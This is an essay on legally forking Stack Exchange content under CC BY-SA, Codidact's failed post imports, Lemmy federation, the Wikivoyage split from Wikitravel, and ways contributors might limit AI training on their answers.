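Someone who wants to copy a whole Stack Exchange site can't rely on owning the posts, and has to follow the public licence for each one. In practice this means:

1. *Get the text.* The official data dump comes with a promise about AI training, but volunteers publish copies without one. Images have to come from somewhere else.
2. *Keep the credits.* Each copied post needs its authors' names and a link to the original. The dump doesn't include email addresses or passwords, so the authors won't have accounts on the new site. Codidact created placeholder accounts for them.
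3. *State the licence version.* Posts from before 8 April 2011 are under version 2.5 of CC BY-SA, those from then until 1 May 2018 are under 3.0, and later ones are under 4.0. An edit made after one of these dates is under the newer version.
4. *Mark changes.* If someone on the new site corrects an old answer, readers must be able to see that it has changed. A public edit history does this well.
5. *Use a compatible licence.* An edited version of an imported post must stay under CC BY-SA, in the same version or a later one. The site can use a different licence for entirely new posts.
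6. *Avoid the old site's name.* The licence covers the text but not the company's trademarks. Creative Commons' *Internet Brands and Wikimedia* (2012) adds that people who reuse a work mustn't suggest that its author endorses them. A fork therefore shouldn't present placeholder accounts as people who have joined.

The fifth step also prevents the new site from forbidding AI training on the imported posts, because CC BY-SA does not let anyone add restrictions. A fork that tried to do so would be open to the same objection contributors made to Stack Exchange's data dump conditions.

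Reddit and Quora can't be forked this way because their posts carry no such public licence. If the founders of a new site asked every author for permission, a discussion with forty participants would have gaps wherever someone refused or didn't reply. Wu and colleagues suggest tools that would let members of such sites donate copies of their own posts to a shared archive. This would be lawful if each person donated only what they wrote, but the archive would lack posts by people who have left the site. On an old forum, that is probably most of the people who wrote the good answers.

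### Codidact

Codidact began in October 2019, after Stack Exchange dismissed the moderator Monica Cellio, who now leads Codidact's community work. It has 17 communities on subjects such as software, cooking and Judaism, while Wu and colleagues count 173 sites on Stack Exchange.

Codidact's legal structure is a response to what happened at Stack Exchange. The Codidact Foundation is a British community interest company, which must by law work for the public good. According to Codidact, it has no shareholders and puts its income back into the organisation. It depends on donations, and each community has its own volunteer moderators. Cellio wrote in 2020 that the project would be a failure if it became a second Stack Exchange. Open-source software would protect against this, Cellio argued, because a community that thinks Codidact has strayed from its aims can run the software itself.

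The default licence for a post is usually CC BY-SA, but authors can choose CC0, which gives up all rights. This choice is easy to overlook, and one user quoted in Codidact's *Posts tagged license* had posted under the default by mistake and couldn't change it to CC0 afterwards.

Codidact could have started with millions of answers from Stack Exchange, but in 2019 it imported posts for only a few communities. Its writing community got essentially a full copy of the Stack Exchange site on the same subject, and its scientific speculation community got part of another Stack Exchange site.

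The imports didn't bring people to Codidact. In *Importing StackExchange dumps*, Canina had supported the idea at first but concluded by October 2020 that a full copy made the new site "basically indistinguishable from the old one". A visitor had no reason to choose Codidact when people were still adding new posts to Stack Exchange. Canina would make an exception for a Stack Exchange site that was about to close, because the copy would preserve posts that people could no longer read at the old address.

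The copied posts may even have made things worse. The author of *We should delete all old imported content* pointed out that the three communities with mass imports were among Codidact's four least active, and searched for the titles of some posts on Google and Bing:

- An imported post from the outdoors community didn't appear in the first two pages of results, while the original on Stack Exchange came first.
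- A new post from the same community didn't appear either.
- A new post from the electrical engineering community, which had imported nothing in bulk, came third on Google and first on Bing.

The author thought that search engines were treating whole communities as copies and hiding their original posts too. The evidence is thin, because it consists of one search of each kind, and a community with few readers would tend to rank badly anyway. The community on Judaism, which had imported a small selection of posts, had mixed results. The explanation is still plausible, because many websites copy Stack Exchange for advertising revenue, and a search engine has little reason to show the same text twice.

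Codidact eventually removed most of the imported posts and has no plans for more large imports. The communities decided what to delete, and the writing community wanted to keep posts that its members had improved or answered. Some people also opposed a tool for importing one's own posts. An answer to *Add an option to import one's Q&A from Stackexchange to Codidact* warned that the tool would make Codidact look like any other site that scrapes Stack Exchange.

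After the 2023 strike, some contributors who had been using both Stack Exchange and Codidact stopped using Stack Exchange. A few added "moved to Codidact" to their Stack Exchange usernames. Wu and colleagues' interviewees also described difficulties with Codidact. Its volunteer developers have jobs and live in different time zones, and one interviewee thought the site looked outdated.

One contributor who stopped writing for Stack Overflow in August 2023 gives a more hopeful view in *codidact*, a page on a personal website. The contributor objected to the company's AI features and thought Stack Overflow had largely served its purpose, because people had already asked most of the useful questions. They now write thorough answers to common beginners' questions on Codidact, which gets far less traffic. But a good answer there isn't lost among thousands of poor ones, and it can serve as an example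 to newcomers.

Codidact's software community still describes itself in its guide to licences as "small and trying to grow", which is a fair description of the whole network.

### TopAnswers and Lemmy

Some Stack Exchange contributors instead went to TopAnswers, which is similar to Codidact but smaller. The two sites link to each other from their homepages.

Lemmy, which is closer to Reddit, is forum software that many people run on their own servers. The servers exchange posts, an arrangement called federation, so someone with an account on one can read and reply to discussions on another. If a server's owner starts charging or sells the archive, its users can open accounts elsewhere and still talk to the same people, so they lose much less by leaving than Reddit users do.

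Lemmy soon lost much of the audience it gained from Reddit in 2023. Related programs are growing but are still small. PieFed, which exchanges posts with Lemmy, reached a record of just over 5,000 monthly users in early 2026, a tiny fraction of Reddit's audience.

Federation also spreads copies of each post across many servers, so a discussion can survive if its original server closes. But the copies also make the discussion harder for its authors to delete and give AI developers more places to scrape it from. Traffic on one Lemmy server roughly doubled in 2025, though the server gained only about 4,000 active accounts. Its administrator suspected that at least half of the traffic was automated.

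### How Wikivoyage replaced Wikitravel

Wikivoyage, a travel guide that anyone can edit, is the most useful example of a fork that worked. It started from the text of Wikitravel, which two volunteers founded in 2003 under a Creative Commons share-alike licence. The company Internet Brands bought Wikitravel in 2006 and later added advertising. Many German and Italian contributors left almost immediately, copied the text in their languages and founded Wikivoyage. Most English-speaking contributors stayed for another six years.

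In the blog post *Wikitravel editors abandon Internet Brands, join up with Wikipedia*, a Wikitravel administrator explained why they finally left. The site's software was five years out of date, bug reports went unanswered, and the site's owner, Internet Brands, planned to put a hotel booking tool in the middle of Wikitravel's pages. The company had kept to the terms of the open licence but had refused from the beginning to supply data dumps. In 2012 the site's 40 or so administrators agreed to leave together. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to host a new site, and merged with the existing Wikivoyage.

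#### The lawsuit

Internet Brands sued two volunteers within weeks, though the same administrator had thought this unlikely because the company owned only the site's name and address. It accused them of trademark infringement, unfair competition and conspiracy, and claimed they were trying to "usurp" its community for the foundation's benefit, according to a foundation statement reproduced by Skift (2013). The company didn't claim copyright in the articles, which their writers held.

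The foundation supported the volunteers' defence and filed its own case, asking a Californian court to confirm that the licence allowed the new site. A federal court dismissed Internet Brands' case in November 2012, and the two sides settled in February 2013. Internet Brands gave up "any and all claims" about the creation and operation of the new site, as The Signpost's *News and notes* (2013) reported, and the foundation dropped its case in return.

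The foundation called this a victory, and it was one for Wikivoyage, but it didn't establish much law for anyone else. According to Creative Commons' *Wikimedia Foundation v Internet Brands*, the federal court dismissed the remaining claims because it lacked jurisdiction, and the settlement ended the other case before a court had ruled on the licence. Someone forking Stack Exchange would have a strong argument but no decision from this dispute to rely on. They might also need help with legal costs, since a company can sue individual volunteers, as Internet Brands did.

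#### What moved besides the text

When Wikivoyage officially opened in January 2013, its English version listed 35 administrators, while Wikitravel had at least three who were still active, according to *Ship ahoy! New travel site finally afloat* (Tony1, 2013). Wikivoyage therefore had experienced people to remove spam and settle disputes from the first day. Wikitravel was still getting about 500 edits a day, so not everybody had left.

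The Wikimedia Foundation provided servers, lawyers and many people who already knew how to edit a wiki. It also had some influence over search rankings. The Wikitravel administrator explained that Google ignored most links from Wikipedia to other sites, because Wikipedia labelled them to discourage spammers. Links to Wikitravel and a few other sites had no such label, and nearly every Wikipedia article about a place linked to Wikitravel. A single edit to a list of linked sites could redirect all those links to the new guide. No group leaving Stack Exchange has had comparable support.

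| | Wikivoyage, 2012–13 | Codidact, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Started with nearly all of it | Copied it for a few communities, then removed most of it |
| Moderators | Most moved together | Some moved, at different times |
| Host | An established foundation with its own lawyers | A new organisation run by volunteers |
| Links from well-known sites | Thousands of Wikipedia articles | Nothing comparable |

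By 2018 the English Wikivoyage had more pages and edits than Wikitravel. It now has almost 35,000 articles and about 1,100 active users. A comparison published by Wikivoyage ranked it 31,912th among the world's most popular websites in June 2025 and Wikitravel 64,556th. The administrator had predicted in 2012 that the new site would win "by a mile" and that Wikitravel would die slowly. The first prediction was roughly right, but Wikitravel is still online and has readers more than a decade later, even though it lost most of its administrators at once.

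Wikivoyage has stopped copying from Wikitravel. The licence still allows it, but Wikivoyage believes that duplicate text harms its position in search results, so it asks people to write something new. Wikitravel can't lawfully copy from Wikivoyage, because it would have to credit Wikivoyage and its own rules forbid any mention of the rival site.

Other groups that left Internet Brands' websites did less well. According to the same administrator, a gardening site founded by former members of Dave's Garden had no visible effect on the original, and a site for Audi owners gained a stable audience but stayed smaller than the site its members had left.

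#### Whether a question-and-answer site could do the same

Wikivoyage had an advantage that a question-and-answer site can't easily copy, because a guide to Lisbon is still useful if nobody edits it for a month. Someone who asks a question needs a person who knows the answer to read it within a few days. Forty administrators could keep a travel guide going, but they couldn't answer questions about every programming language, so a new question-and-answer site needs a good number of experts in each subject before it is useful to askers.

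Stack Overflow's decline has partly eased this problem, because a rival could now match its activity with a few hundred committed people, far fewer than it would have needed in 2014. But most of the questions Stack Overflow has lost now go to chatbots, and a fork wouldn't bring them back. There may be room for a smaller site that specialises in questions chatbots answer badly. It would gain little from copying the old questions, which readers can already find on Stack Overflow.

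A full copy would still be valuable as the insurance the founders wanted, because it would no longer be a duplicate if the company closed a site or put it behind a paywall. Wikitravel's administrators discussed their move among themselves before announcing it, and Stack Exchange's contributors could likewise agree in advance where they would go.

### Keeping answers open to people but closed to AI

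Moving to a new site solves only part of the problem for contributors who leave because of AI deals. Codidact promises that it will never sell its users' data and that "we do not cooperate with AI companies collecting data to train LLMs". This addresses the complaint about a company profiting from volunteers, but AI developers can still get most of the answers, which are on public pages under an open licence.

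Anyone who republishes answers or writes new ones has roughly four choices:

| Choice | What readers can do | What it does about AI training |
|---|---|---|
| An open licence such as CC BY-SA | Read, copy, improve and fork | Allows it, with conditions that may not apply |
| A non-commercial licence | Read, and copy for non-commercial purposes | Forbids commercial training only if the developer needs a licence |
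| A login wall | Read after opening an account | Stops many scrapers and helps the site enforce its terms |
| A personal site that blocks crawlers | Read | Stops bots that obey or can't get past the block |

A non-commercial licence probably affects ordinary readers more than AI developers. If a court considers training fair use, the developer can ignore the licence, but a programmer at a small company who wants to paste the code into a product may still need permission from an author who can no longer be reached. The licence would also make a future fork more difficult, because a host that needed advertising income might be unable to use the posts. Contributors can put an edited Stack Exchange answer under such a licence only if they own all of it or get permission from the other authors.

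A login wall does more to keep bots out, but it also keeps out people who arrive from a search engine with an urgent problem and don't want to open an account. Reddit can risk this because people already know it, but a new site depends on strangers finding it. One of the volunteers who run OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Solidarity Protest For the Stack Overflow community* that they had seen a few communities shut themselves off and then lose their users because nobody new came in.

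A personal website gives the author the most control. They can use a robots.txt file to admit search engines and turn away AI crawlers, but crawlers can ignore it. One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees said that Codidact's file could keep out "the crawlers from the ethical companies" and that nothing could be done about the others. Commercial services that detect bots are more effective, though they sometimes block real readers too. The author also owns the copyright and could sue a developer who copied their text, though they generally have to register American works first. However, they lose the votes and corrections that made the answers reliable.

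Where to post depends on what the contributor objects to. Someone who mainly dislikes a company selling their work can post on Codidact under CC BY-SA and accept that AI developers may use it for free. Someone who mainly wants credit would do well to post new answers on a public page under their own name, since a chatbot that looks up the page can link to it. A contributor who wants no AI developer to learn from their work has to give up most of their readers too, because the only fairly safe places to answer are a private group or a conversation with the person who asked.
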